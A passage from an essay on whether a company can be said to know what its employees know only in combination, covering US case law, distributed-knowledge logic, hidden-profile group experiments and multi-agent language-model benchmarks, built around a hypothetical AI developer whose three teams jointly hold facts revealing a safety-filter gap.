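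This approach handles compartmentalization better than pooling does, because it distinguishes a company that failed to pass information along from one that arranged not to receive it. Suppose the AI developer had sold its model to a government agency and certified that the safety filter covered every tool. The developer would not be liable just because three teams held facts that contradicted the certificate. But if an executive had forbidden the teams to compare their findings, the government could cite that order as evidence. This approach works only because the Act covers more than actual knowledge. A court could not use it under a statute limited to actual knowledge without going beyond what the legislature wrote.

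The opinion is less clear about whose recklessness matters. Tatel wrote that jurors could have relied on evidence about SAIC's "systems and structure" to find that the company itself had been reckless. That seems to allow a finding against the company without identifying a reckless employee, which the Massachusetts court would not allow for manslaughter. Tatel's court did not need to settle the point, because it also thought that individual employees might have known enough. Some knew about both the promises to the commission and the other work.

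Even courts that reject pooling can combine one employee's guilty knowledge with another's innocent act, as long as somebody has that knowledge. In 2003 the Fourth Circuit refused to let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew. But as Nyquist and colleagues note, the court also declined to require that the employee who signs a false certificate be the one who knows it is false. The judges feared that companies would otherwise set up separate offices whose staff only signed certificates and knew nothing.

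### What investors were told

Securities fraud raises a similar question. Investors suing a company over an untrue statement must show that it acted with scienter, which means an intent to deceive or a serious form of recklessness. The spokesperson may have believed the statement while another employee knew it was untrue.

In *Southland Securities Corp. v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit considered the officials who made or approved the company's statement, or supplied information for it, and refused to judge the statement against everything the staff knew. A federal judge in New York had taken a similar view in 1988 in *First Equity*, a case against Standard & Poor's, accepting that a company may have its employees' collective knowledge but not a culpable state of mind that no single employee has. According to Cowin, however, another judge in the same court allowed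 investors to base a company's mental state on collective knowledge and intent in the 2005 litigation over the collapse of the telephone company WorldCom.

The Seventh Circuit's reasoning in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008) differs from pooling, although the decision can look like support for it. The court was wary of inferring a collective intent to deceive because, as Judge Richard Posner explained, a junior employee's mistake can end up in an executive's statement without anybody committing fraud. Posner added that some statements are so badly wrong that somebody senior must have known. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none, investors could reasonably infer fraud before they could name the person responsible.

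Posner's example is about evidence, not about combining what different employees know. Investors usually have to set out their case before they can see the company's internal documents, so they may have good reason to believe that some executive lied but not know which one. A court that lets them proceed still assumes that a guilty individual exists. In the AI developer's case, we know that there is no such person, so the assumption would be false.

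Other courts have moved between these positions. In a 2005 case against the tyre maker Bridgestone, the Sixth Circuit seemed to attribute to a company whatever any officer or agent knew within the scope of the job. Nyquist and colleagues cite the case as recognizing a form of collective scienter, and note that the Third Circuit declined in 2013 to either accept or reject the idea. The Sixth Circuit retreated in *Omnicare* in 2014. It now considers the state of mind of the people who made the statement, those who prepared, reviewed or approved it, and senior managers or directors who recklessly disregarded or tolerated it afterwards.

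The Second Circuit's *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) is the closest of these cases to the three-team example, because it concerned a product's safety. The companies behind a line of surgical gowns had told the public that the gowns gave a high level of protection against infection. Investors alleged that several employees knew the gowns had failed tests. The court did not allow the suit to proceed, because the investors had not connected those employees with the statements. Like the Seventh Circuit, it accepted that in exceptional cases a false statement might be dramatic enough to justify inferring that the company's senior officials knew it was false.

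These decisions depend on the connection between knowledge and speech. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar requirement to newspapers in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The *Times* had published an advertisement containing errors that news stories in its own files could have exposed. The court held that the presence of those stories did not establish that the newspaper "knew" of the errors, because the people responsible for the advertisement had to have the required state of mind. Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* treats this as a rejection of collective knowledge. That reading is too broad, because the court was protecting criticism of public officials from liability for honest mistakes. But the case does undermine the idea that a company always knows what is in its files.

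For the AI developer, the result may depend on what it says about the product. If it told investors that the filter covered every tool, a court would ask what the people who drafted and approved that statement knew. The court might also count a safeguards engineer's knowledge of the gap in coverage if the engineer supplied information for the statement, but probably not if the engineer had no part in it, however serious the gap was.

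### The San Bruno prosecution

The case that critics most often cite as a conviction based on employees' combined knowledge is the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). On 9 September 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. Federal prosecutors later charged the company, but no individual, with "knowing and willful" violations of the Pipeline Safety Act. The charges concerned its records and its procedures for finding threats to its pipelines. NBC Bay Area reported that Judge Thelton Henderson told the jury the case was "not about the cause of the San Bruno explosion".

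On 9 August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of five of the eleven pipeline charges and of obstructing the accident investigation. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reported that prosecutors had relied on collective knowledge without establishing "the 'guilty mind' of any particular employee". Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, called the case the first in decades to hold a company liable for a knowing and wilful crime on a theory of collective intent. According to Solow, the judge told the jury that it could combine employees' knowledge and that a legal duty on the company could establish wilfulness.

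These accounts fit Henderson's pretrial ruling better than they fit the jury instructions. A prosecutor had told the grand jury that PG&E could act wilfully through "the actions of all of its employees". The company asked Henderson to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had combined the intent of different employees, but he refused in December 2015. Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, quote the main step in his reasoning, which was that PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules, and if its employees' knowledge showed that it had failed to carry out that duty, the company had "willfully" disregarded it. Henderson relied on the trucking cases, especially the one about the sick driver at Winchester.

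That ruling comes close to accepting collective intent, but it settled less than commentators have suggested. A grand jury decides only whether to bring charges, and a judge may dismiss those charges for an error in the grand jury's proceedings only if the error prejudiced the defendant. Henderson also denied that the prosecutor had asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information. He saw the issue as whether employees had known of a duty and disregarded it.

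The instructions for the trial jury were different. Nyquist and colleagues cite an order of 26 July 2016, two weeks before the verdict, which contained Instruction No. 28, "Willful Intent of a Corporation". Under it, jurors could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so. Nyquist and colleagues cite the order itself, so their account is more reliable on this point than Solow's general description. Solow may still be right that the jury could combine employees' knowledge to decide what PG&E knew, but to convict, it also had to find an employee who had acted wilfully.

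Jurors heard evidence about individual employees who might have had the required knowledge. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors showed a senior engineer, Todd Arnett, emails from 2009 about errors in PG&E's pipeline data. In one, Brian McCoy wrote that two employees were "under the impression" that information in the record system was wrong. He added that staff often used the data after checking only a pipe's wall thickness, and concluded, "Got to trust something, though." Arnett had helped to verify the maximum pressure on the line that later exploded. He said no when the company's lawyer asked whether he had ever knowingly and wilfully broken a pipeline rule, according to CBS News' *PG&E Engineer*.

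An engineer can doubt the data without deciding to break the law. In the defence's opening statement, published as *Bauer Opening*, PG&E's lawyer told jurors to ask whether the company's people had understood a clear rule and purposely decided to violate it. The U.S. Attorney said in *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding And Multiple Violations* (2016) that the verdict reflected "the choices and priorities set at the top" and not the work of employees in the field. The verdict did not identify the employee whose wilfulness the jury accepted.

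Employees may have been guilty even though only the company stood trial. Prosecutors may believe that one of several managers acted wilfully but be unable to prove which one, or they may prefer to pursue the firm. San Bruno's mayor, Jim Ruane, told Courthouse News that he was disappointed that no PG&E employee was prosecuted. The maximum fine was $500,000 on each count, or $3 million for the six convictions. State regulators had already penalized PG&E $1.6 billion over the explosion, so the criminal case mattered mainly for the condemnation that a conviction carries.

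### Why intent does not add up

An example shows how collective intent differs from pooled knowledge. One employee certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest, while another knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows about both. A supporter of collective intent would add that the company therefore lied, even though neither employee did. Nyquist and colleagues, who use a version of this example, point out that this claim would in effect make it easier to find a company guilty than a person.

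Courts have generally refused to find that a company had intent by combining what different employees thought, and these include some courts that accept pooled knowledge. In a 1990 case against LBS Bank, a federal judge in Pennsylvania wrote that a company acquires the collective knowledge of its employees but that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". At least one of the bank's agents had to have intended to join the conspiracy. In the government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris in 2009, the federal appeals court in the District of Columbia said it was "dubious" of inferring fraud from a conflict between a company's public statements and what its employees collectively knew.

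Crudo and Schalkwyk explain the difference by suggesting that knowledge is a matter of quantity and intent a matter of quality. Employees can each know part of something, and the parts can be put together, but combining their innocent purposes does not produce a guilty one. This is persuasive about intent, but it understates a similar problem with pooling knowledge. Combining the AI developer's three facts does not supply the conclusion that nobody drew from them.

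A few decisions do not fit the pattern. In 1986 a federal judge in Louisiana found that a gas company had committed mail fraud because it was blind to "obvious truths". He had stated that an employee must have the intent, but he did not discuss any one employee's intent. In 1997 New Hampshire's highest court upheld a college fraternity's conviction over underage drinking, reasoning that the fraternity's mental state depended on the knowledge of its agents. The court treated the fraternity as reckless, which sounds like the theory that Massachusetts later rejected. But there was evidence that members knew about the drinking, so the court may not have needed to combine their knowledge.

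Prosecutors made their most ambitious attempt to extend the theory in the same federal court as the PG&E case, when they accused FedEx of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. Conspiracy is a crime of agreement, not a failure to carry out a regulatory duty. In April 2016 the judge rejected FedEx's argument that the grand jury instructions required dismissing the charges. According to Nyquist and colleagues, he found that FedEx had not shown that the instructions endorsed collective intent, and the prosecutors appear to have understood them as covering only knowledge. Crudo and Schalkwyk call the ruling the first application of collective intent to a crime of agreement, but it was narrower than that. The case ended before the judge had to decide what to tell the trial jury.

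### The Justice Department steps back

On 9 June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a statute against bribing foreign officials. The department told federal prosecutors to focus on misconduct by individuals and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, contrasted this approach with "collective knowledge theories".

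Galeotti and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, extended the point at a conference that December. Nyquist and colleagues report that, according to both men, prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct can fairly be imputed to it. Galeotti did not want companies held liable for knowledge spread among their staff, though he acknowledged there might be exceptions. The lawyers' account of March 2026 treats this as the department's current position.

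The new policy requires more of prosecutors than the courts do in one respect. Under the instruction in the PG&E trial, jurors had to find that some employee had acted wilfully, but prosecutors did not have to be ready to charge that person. Under the policy Blanche and Galeotti described, they normally would have to be. Nyquist and colleagues see little difference between the policy and existing law on pooling employees' knowledge, at least for crimes that require intent. They advise companies and call the change welcome for potential defendants, but their reading agrees with the decisions, since collective knowledge has rarely decided a federal criminal case by itself.

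Under the statements, prosecutors can still pursue a company that benefits from keeping its teams apart. They can look for an employee who deliberately separated the facts, or argue that the company's policies show a guilty state of mind. Nyquist and colleagues warn firms against appearing to take advantage of such divisions, because the department may regard them as intentional. A later administration could change the policy and prosecute present conduct if the time limit had not expired. State prosecutors do not have to follow the policy, and those in Massachusetts can still combine what employees know when a statute requires only knowledge.

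## What scattered facts add up to, and why groups fail to combine them

When courts pool what employees know, they seldom say whether the pool includes the conclusions that follow from the employees' facts. Logicians call a pool that includes them distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from everything its members know, taken together. The AI developer's three teams have distributed knowledge of the hazard, although nobody at the company is aware of it. Distributed knowledge is often of little practical use, because groups of people and teams of AI agents frequently miss conclusions that their members' facts support.

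### What it can mean for a group to know

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, were studying networks of computers in which no machine has the whole picture. They separated several things that people might mean by saying that a group knows something:

- Distributed knowledge: somebody who knew everything that each member knows would know it.
- Someone knows: at least one member knows it.
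- Everyone knows: each member knows it.
- Common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Each item on the list implies the ones above it. The AI developer has only distributed knowledge of the hazard. If the junior engineer who attends all three teams' meetings works it out, someone knows. If the engineer writes to every employee separately and they all read the message, everyone knows. Common knowledge requires something more public, such as an announcement at a meeting the whole staff attends.

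Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to illustrate the difference between everyone knowing a fact and the fact being common knowledge. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. Their father announces this anyway, and asks whether either of them can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. She must therefore be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way. When the father asks again, both say yes. If he had instead told each child privately, neither could have worked it out. Private warnings to three teams at a company could similarly leave each team unsure whether the others know, and each might assume that another will stop the release.

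Common knowledge would be too strict a test for corporate knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that a group cannot attain it by sending messages that might fail to arrive, and most office communication relies on such messages.

They also call the work of turning distributed knowledge into something a member knows "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, in which each machine in a network is waiting for another and none can proceed. The machines' separate states together establish the deadlock, but somebody has to run a detection program to find it. Nobody at the AI developer has taken the equivalent step.

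### Eight possible worlds

The usual formal definition of distributed knowledge, set out in the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A person knows a claim if it is true in every world that the person cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if it is true in every world that no member can rule out. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the sets of worlds that three members still consider possible, the group is left with W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ W₃, the worlds in all three sets.

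The three-team example involves three yes-or-no questions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds.

| World | Can the model do the dangerous task with the tool? | Does the tool ship on Monday? | Does the filter miss the tool? | Teams that can rule this world out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Safeguards |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Product |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Evaluation |
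| 5 | Yes | No | No | Product, safeguards |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Evaluation, safeguards |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Evaluation, product |
| 8 | No | No | No | All three |

Each team can rule out all but four worlds. The evaluation team, for example, cannot tell which of worlds 1, 2, 3 and 5 is the actual one. The hazard exists only in world 1, so no team can confirm it or rule it out alone. But world 1 is the only world consistent with everything the three teams know, so together they have distributed knowledge of the hazard.

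No two of the teams could establish that there will be a hazard by pooling what they know. If the evaluation and safeguards teams compared notes, worlds 1 and 3 would still be possible, and they would know only that there will be a hazard if the tool ships on Monday. They would then have a good reason to ask the product team for the date. A company can therefore hold a useful meeting about a danger and still not know of it, because a team with a necessary fact was absent.

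In *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) describe distributed knowledge as hypothetical. It is what a group's members could learn by combining what they know, even if they never do. Philosophers disagree about whether it counts as the group's own knowledge.

### Where the definition goes wrong

On this definition, people and groups know every logical consequence of what they know. Logicians call this assumption logical omniscience, and it is the only assumption about agents' beliefs in the basic system of *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion*. It can be very unrealistic. Some encryption systems publish the product of two very large prime numbers and are secure only as long as nobody can find the primes in a reasonable time. But a number's factors are the same in every possible world, so by this definition anyone who has read the number already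 knows them.

This does little damage when the conclusion is as easy to draw as in the three-team example, but it matters far more when drawing it takes months of analysis. A court that applied the definition literally would convict a company of knowing something its best engineers could not have worked out by the release date.

False beliefs cause a different problem. Halpern and Moses count only true things as known, but employees are often wrong. Suppose the safeguards team mistakenly believes that the filter checks the tool. World 2 is then the only one left, and the pooled belief is that the release is safe. If an engineer elsewhere in the company also correctly believes that the filter misses the tool, the staff have between them ruled out all eight worlds. When no worlds remain, every claim is trivially true, so the company would believe both that there is a hazard and that there isn't.

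Each employee's beliefs can thus be consistent even when the company's combined beliefs are not. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) notes that many definitions of pooled belief need a ranking of people or situations to settle such conflicts. Its own solution is to merge only the agents' observations and work out the rest from them. A jury might similarly ask which employee had actually examined the filter, but it would then have to judge whom to believe, which goes beyond adding facts together.

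A group cannot always reach its distributed knowledge by talking, however long its members talk. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed* (1995), van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer gave an example in which the group's knowledge included a claim that did not follow from what the members knew individually. The example violates what *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) calls the principle of full communication, which says that if a group has distributed knowledge of a claim, the claim follows from statements that individual members know to be true.

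Galimullin and Kuijer explain how a group can fail to combine what its members know. One person has ruled out one possibility and a colleague has ruled out another, but their language contains no statement that is true of one possibility and false of the other. Together they have excluded both, yet neither can tell the other which one to cross off. Roughly the same thing would happen if two engineers had each ruled out a different fault, but their company's report form had a single box for both. Each could report only that a fault of this type was still possible, and anyone who read both forms would think so too, although together the engineers had ruled out both faults. They could solve the problem by going to the machine and pointing to what each had ruled out.

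In other cases, talking changes the fact itself. One example is the statement "the tool ships on Monday and the safeguards team does not know it". The product team knows the first half, and the safeguards team can tell that it has not heard a date. Together they have distributed knowledge of the whole statement, but it becomes false as soon as the product team passes on the date. Galimullin and Kuijer therefore treat distributed knowledge as a description of how things stood before anybody spoke. That suits a criminal trial, where the question is what the company knew when it acted.

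These results have little bearing on the three teams, because each could state its fact in one short sentence. A more practical obstacle is that people mostly look for answers to questions they are already asking. In *Group knowledge in interrogative epistemology*, Baltag, Boddy and Smets (2018) take account of each member's questions and conclude that what a group can really come to know typically lies between its common knowledge and its distributed knowledge. The evaluation team had asked what the model could do, the product team when the tool would ship, and the safeguards team what the filter covered, but none had asked what users would be able to do on Monday.

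### Adding up uncertain evidence

Employees more often have hints than settled facts, and hints can add up too. Suppose that 1% of releases have a hazard of this kind, so that the odds are 1 to 99. Each of the three teams notices a different warning sign, and each sign is five times as likely to appear if the hazard is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, every independent sign multiplies the odds by five:

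- One sign: odds of 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or 4.8%.
- Two signs: odds of 25 to 99, a probability of 25/124, or 20.2%.
- Three signs: odds of 125 to 99, a probability of 125/224, or 55.8%.

Each team sees a risk of about one in twenty, and might reasonably do no more than mention it in a weekly report. Someone who saw all three signs would put the probability of the hazard at 55.8%, which is more likely than not but well short of the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge of a result. Combined signs like these would suggest at most that the company ran a substantial risk.

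The multiplication works only if, both when the hazard is real and when it is not, the appearance of one sign does not make another more or less likely. If all three teams are repeating one test result they saw on the same dashboard, there is only one sign, and the probability remains 4.8% however many teams report it. A prosecutor who shows a jury three worried emails would need to establish that they did not have the same source.

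Teams can also lose the benefit of combining what they know by exchanging estimates instead of evidence. Averaging three estimates of 4.8% still gives 4.8%. Multiplying the three teams' odds together gives a probability of about 0.013%, which is far too low because it counts the small starting probability three times. Dividing that product twice by the starting odds gives the correct odds of 125 to 99. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) calls this corrected Bayesian pooling.

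Even the corrected method fails when facts matter only in combination. In Chu and Shen's example, one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector they know about, so they learn nothing from each other's estimates. If they name the connectors, they know immediately whether the two match.

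The three teams' facts also establish the hazard only in combination. If all eight worlds were equally likely initially, each team would put the chance of the hazard at 25%. Corrected pooling would combine those estimates into about 64%, even though the facts together make the hazard certain. A company that asks each team only for a risk score may therefore miss a danger that would be obvious from the teams' combined notes.

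### The student president experiment

Psychologists have studied how people handle scattered facts since the 1980s. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University in Ohio to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 items about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. The students read the descriptions alone, handed them back, and then met in groups of four to pick the best candidate.

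Some groups received complete descriptions of the candidates. In others, each member received only part of the information, although the group as a whole had all of it. In one version, every member read all four of candidate A's bad points but only two of A's eight good points, a different two for each member. Every member also read all four of candidate B's good points but only one of B's bad points. B looked better to each member, but if they had pooled what they had read, they would have discovered that A was the strongest candidate.

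A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups with complete descriptions but only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion made matters worse in the version that favoured B, raising the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%. The instructions had told everyone that other members might have different information, so ignorance of the set-up does not explain the result. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided information all happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

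Stasser and Titus offered two explanations. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already think, and a fact that four people know has four chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given item, an item that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time, while one that all four know will come up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time. The discussion can therefore consist mostly of things that everybody already knew, even if no one hides anything.

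In another version, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C. These groups chose A no more often than the others did, although the researchers had expected the disagreement to make members argue and bring out more facts.

Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. They found that groups discussed facts everyone had more than facts only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts. Groups did better when they brought out more of the facts that only one member had. Meeting in person was no better than communicating by computer.

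Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still fail even if they shared every relevant fact, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they started with.

The three teams at the AI developer had an easier problem than the students in these experiments, but worse conditions for solving it. The best candidate in the experiments was best only by a count of many small good and bad points. The three teams' facts are conclusive when combined, so a group that heard all three would be much less likely to go wrong. But the students sat in one room with a question to answer and a warning that their information might differ, while the three teams never met and nobody had asked them the question.

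If ordinary, well-meaning groups so often fail to combine what their members know, a company's failure to do so is weak evidence that anybody wanted to keep the facts apart. The frequency of such failures also undermines the First Circuit's reasoning in the Bank of New England case that a corporation's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. But psychologists have documented this problem for forty years, so a firm cannot easily claim to be surprised by it.

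### Disasters that nobody put together

The sociologist Barry Turner studied how information becomes scattered in organizations. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he read 84 official British accident reports published between 1965 and 1975. He concluded that disasters usually have a long incubation period, during which events that contradict people's beliefs about the danger pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them.

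One of the cases Turner examined most closely was a collision at Hixon, Staffordshire, in January 1968. An express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a level crossing, killing eleven people. The crossing was a new automatic type that gave road users only 24 seconds' warning of a train. The transporter, moving at walking pace, needed about a minute to get across. Railway officials knew how much warning the crossing gave, and the haulage crew knew how slowly they were moving, but nobody compared the two. Drivers with exceptional loads were supposed to telephone the signalman first, according to a notice at the crossing, but the crew did not call.

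Turner called this kind of situation a "variable disjunction of information". Several parties are dealing with the same problem, but they have different information and so understand it differently. Combining their views takes time and effort, and people rarely make that effort until they suspect something is wrong.

Turner also distinguished facts that people had but did not assemble from facts that nobody had, facts whose importance people missed, and facts that had no place in their way of thinking. Facts may go unassembled because separate departments or firms hold them, because they are buried in irrelevant material, or because someone is withholding them. The difference matters to a prosecutor because, of these, only withholding suggests a guilty state of mind.

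Scattered information was far from the only cause of the disasters in Turner's reports. In 1966 a coal tip slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan, in Wales, and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local people had complained about the tips for years. Unlike the AI developer's teams, the officials at Aberfan had heard the warning, but they dismissed it.

An important weakness of Turner's evidence is that an inquiry works backwards from the disaster, so its members already know which facts mattered. Before the accident, those facts were mixed in with thousands of others, many of which suggested different conclusions. Turner himself warned that a problem looks much better defined after a disaster than it did to the people who faced it. Accident reports also don't show how often facts were just as scattered and nothing happened, so Hixon illustrates how a company or a railway can fail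 to see a danger, but not how common such failures are.

### The same task for AI agents

Researchers have since given hidden-profile tasks to teams of AI agents, which are language-model programs that exchange written messages. Agents have no careers to protect and no rival departments, so office politics cannot explain their failures.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose among three places to go in an emergency. They share seven facts, and each also has one fact the others lack. One agent's fact is that the river is just below the bridge, and another's is that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. Either fact alone leaves the bridge open as a route, but together they rule it out, much as the three teams' facts jointly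 establish the hazard.

Across 15 AI models, teams with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best team, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, groups of people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. On the same tasks, teams built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion, and single GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts scored 73.3%.

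Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 teams did best with 15 rounds of messages and worse with 20. Larger teams gained less from discussion, which added about 35 percentage points to the accuracy of three-agent teams but less than one point for teams of seven. Telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7%.

Requiring the agents to share information worked much better. When each agent had to post everything it knew in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. It reached 80% under a less demanding procedure, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarized the evidence before voting. Nobody told the agents in that procedure that their information differed. The agents could evidently combine facts once they had them, and their main failure was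 in not sharing them.

*Silo-Bench* (2026), a study of 1,620 experiments, found that agents actively exchanged information but could not integrate it, and that teams in which a leader emerged did worse on complex tasks. Its findings may differ from HiddenBench's because the two studies set different kinds of problem. An agent in HiddenBench has little left to work out once it has a dozen short facts, whereas a team can fail at a harder problem even after every agent has shared its information.

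Newer models do better on some of this work. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests teams on realistic problems drawn from contracts, company filings, medical records and software. Each problem has a set of key facts. As with the three teams' facts, each is needed for the answer, and together they are enough to reach it. Across eight models, dividing the key facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in longer documents. The drops differed greatly between tasks, including for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test.

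| Task | One agent with all the key facts | Key facts divided among agents | Agents must also find the facts in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| Tax calculations | 93% | 91% | 22% |
| Findings from company filings | 87% | 87% | 63% |
| Medical-record review | 97% | 66% | 38% |
| Questions about software code | 84% | 44% | 25% |
| Repairing software | 72% | 19% | 17% |

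Dividing the facts barely lowered GPT-5.5's scores in contract, tax and finance work, but lowered them a great deal in software. Each task had only 12 to 45 problems. Park and colleagues had also used GPT-5.5 to check that their problems were solvable, which probably inflates its scores in the first column. A single agent with all the documents managed only 40% on the tax calculations, so the collapse there is not mainly a failure of teamwork. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the figures are better evidence of where teams go wrong than of how often current ones do.

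Park and colleagues traced some of the losses to the questions agents asked. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent chose who would speak and asked them a question. When one agent held nearly all the key facts, the coordinator's question was often too narrow to bring them out. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra loss. Similarly, a release manager who asks the safeguards team whether the filter is working could get a truthful yes and never hear that the filter does not cover the new tool.

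Sometimes, though, the person with the facts cannot tell which one matters until someone asks. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with an entry for every code. With very short messages, the pair answered all 100 problems correctly when the first agent began by naming its code, and 74 when the second agent had to send entries without knowing which one mattered. The safeguards team is in a similar position, since it knows of many things the filter does not cover but cannot tell which matters until it learns what is about to ship.

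Irrelevant messages did as much harm as missing ones. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, some agents had documents to read but no key facts, and they contributed anyway. Teams succeeded 21% of the time when the final decision-maker saw all the messages and 69% when the researchers removed those agents' contributions, although the key facts were available in both cases. This is Turner's problem of facts buried in irrelevant material, and it counts against the idea that a company could protect itself by sending everything to everyone.

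AI decision-makers also mistakenly count one signal several times. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of facts, each tagged with the names of the agents who held it. The models gave extra weight to facts with many names, although the researchers had handed the same fact to several agents and nobody had checked it independently. When misleading facts were widely shared and the useful ones were not, removing or shuffling the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points.

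## Whether a group can believe what no member believes

Distributed knowledge is what the members of a group could learn by putting together everything they know. Philosophers who study groups ask a different question: when does a group itself believe or know something? Many of their examples concern groups whose official view differs from their members' private views, such as a jury that has to disregard something every juror has heard. The three-team example is harder because nobody at the AI developer believes there is a hazard or has even considered the possibility.

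*Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) uses the philosopher J. Adam Carter's distinction between a moderate and a radical claim. The moderate claim is that a group can know something that none of its members knows, and the radical claim is that it can know something that none of them is even aware of. The AI developer could know of the hazard only if the radical claim is true, but several of the best-known accounts of group belief support only the moderate one.

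### Counting the members who believe it

On the simplest account, a group believes something if all or most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes the label "summative" for such accounts to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who rejects them. Anthony Quinton defended one in 1975. Kallestrup's *Knowledge-Qua in Groups* (2025) quotes his example: when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions, we mean only that all or most industrial workers are.

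Readers who know the court cases may misunderstand the label "summative". On a summative account, a group's belief depends on how many members share it, whereas the collective knowledge doctrine combines different beliefs held by different people. If courts adopted a simple summative account, convicting a company would be harder than under respondeat superior, because one employee's knowledge would rarely be enough.

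Counting every member equally makes little sense for an organization. In Kallestrup's example, a university's senior managers know that it faces a deficit. Most of the staff may have no idea, but it seems right to say that the university knows. Kallestrup therefore counts only "operative members", who have the authority to make decisions for the group, and allows that in some groups one of them is enough. This is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s focus on high managerial agents. The junior engineer who worked out the hazard by attending all three teams' meetings has no such authority, so on this account the company still would not know.

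Members also know many things that have nothing to do with the group. Suppose the same people run a library committee and a tennis club. They all know how many points win a tiebreak, but it would be odd to say the library committee knows it. To avoid this, Kallestrup counts only what people know through their roles in the group. Diamantis had complained in 2019 that philosophers neglected this difference. All of a company's employees might believe that Russia tampered with the 2016 American election, but they would not believe it as employees. Kallestrup's restriction resembles the legal requirement that employees learn a fact within the scope of their work.

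The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes another problem with counting members' beliefs in The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know*. She imagines 99 prison guards who know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. A third have good reason to think that Alan alone is planning one, another third think it is Bart, and the rest think it is Chris. All 99 believe that someone is planning an escape, but 66 believe that it isn't Alan, 66 that it isn't Bart and 66 that it isn't Chris. If the group believes whatever most guards believe, it believes both that someone is planning an escape and that none of the three possible suspects is.

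Lackey's own account is a compromise. She requires that some members, perhaps a significant share of those with authority over the matter, believe the claim for good reasons, and that their reasons fit together. The guards' reasons conflict, so as a group they are not justified in believing that anyone is planning an escape.

None of these refinements would help someone prosecuting the AI developer, because no one at the company believes that the release is dangerous. This is a problem for the prosecution whether the law requires a majority, a few senior managers or only one employee to hold that belief.

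### Committing to a view together

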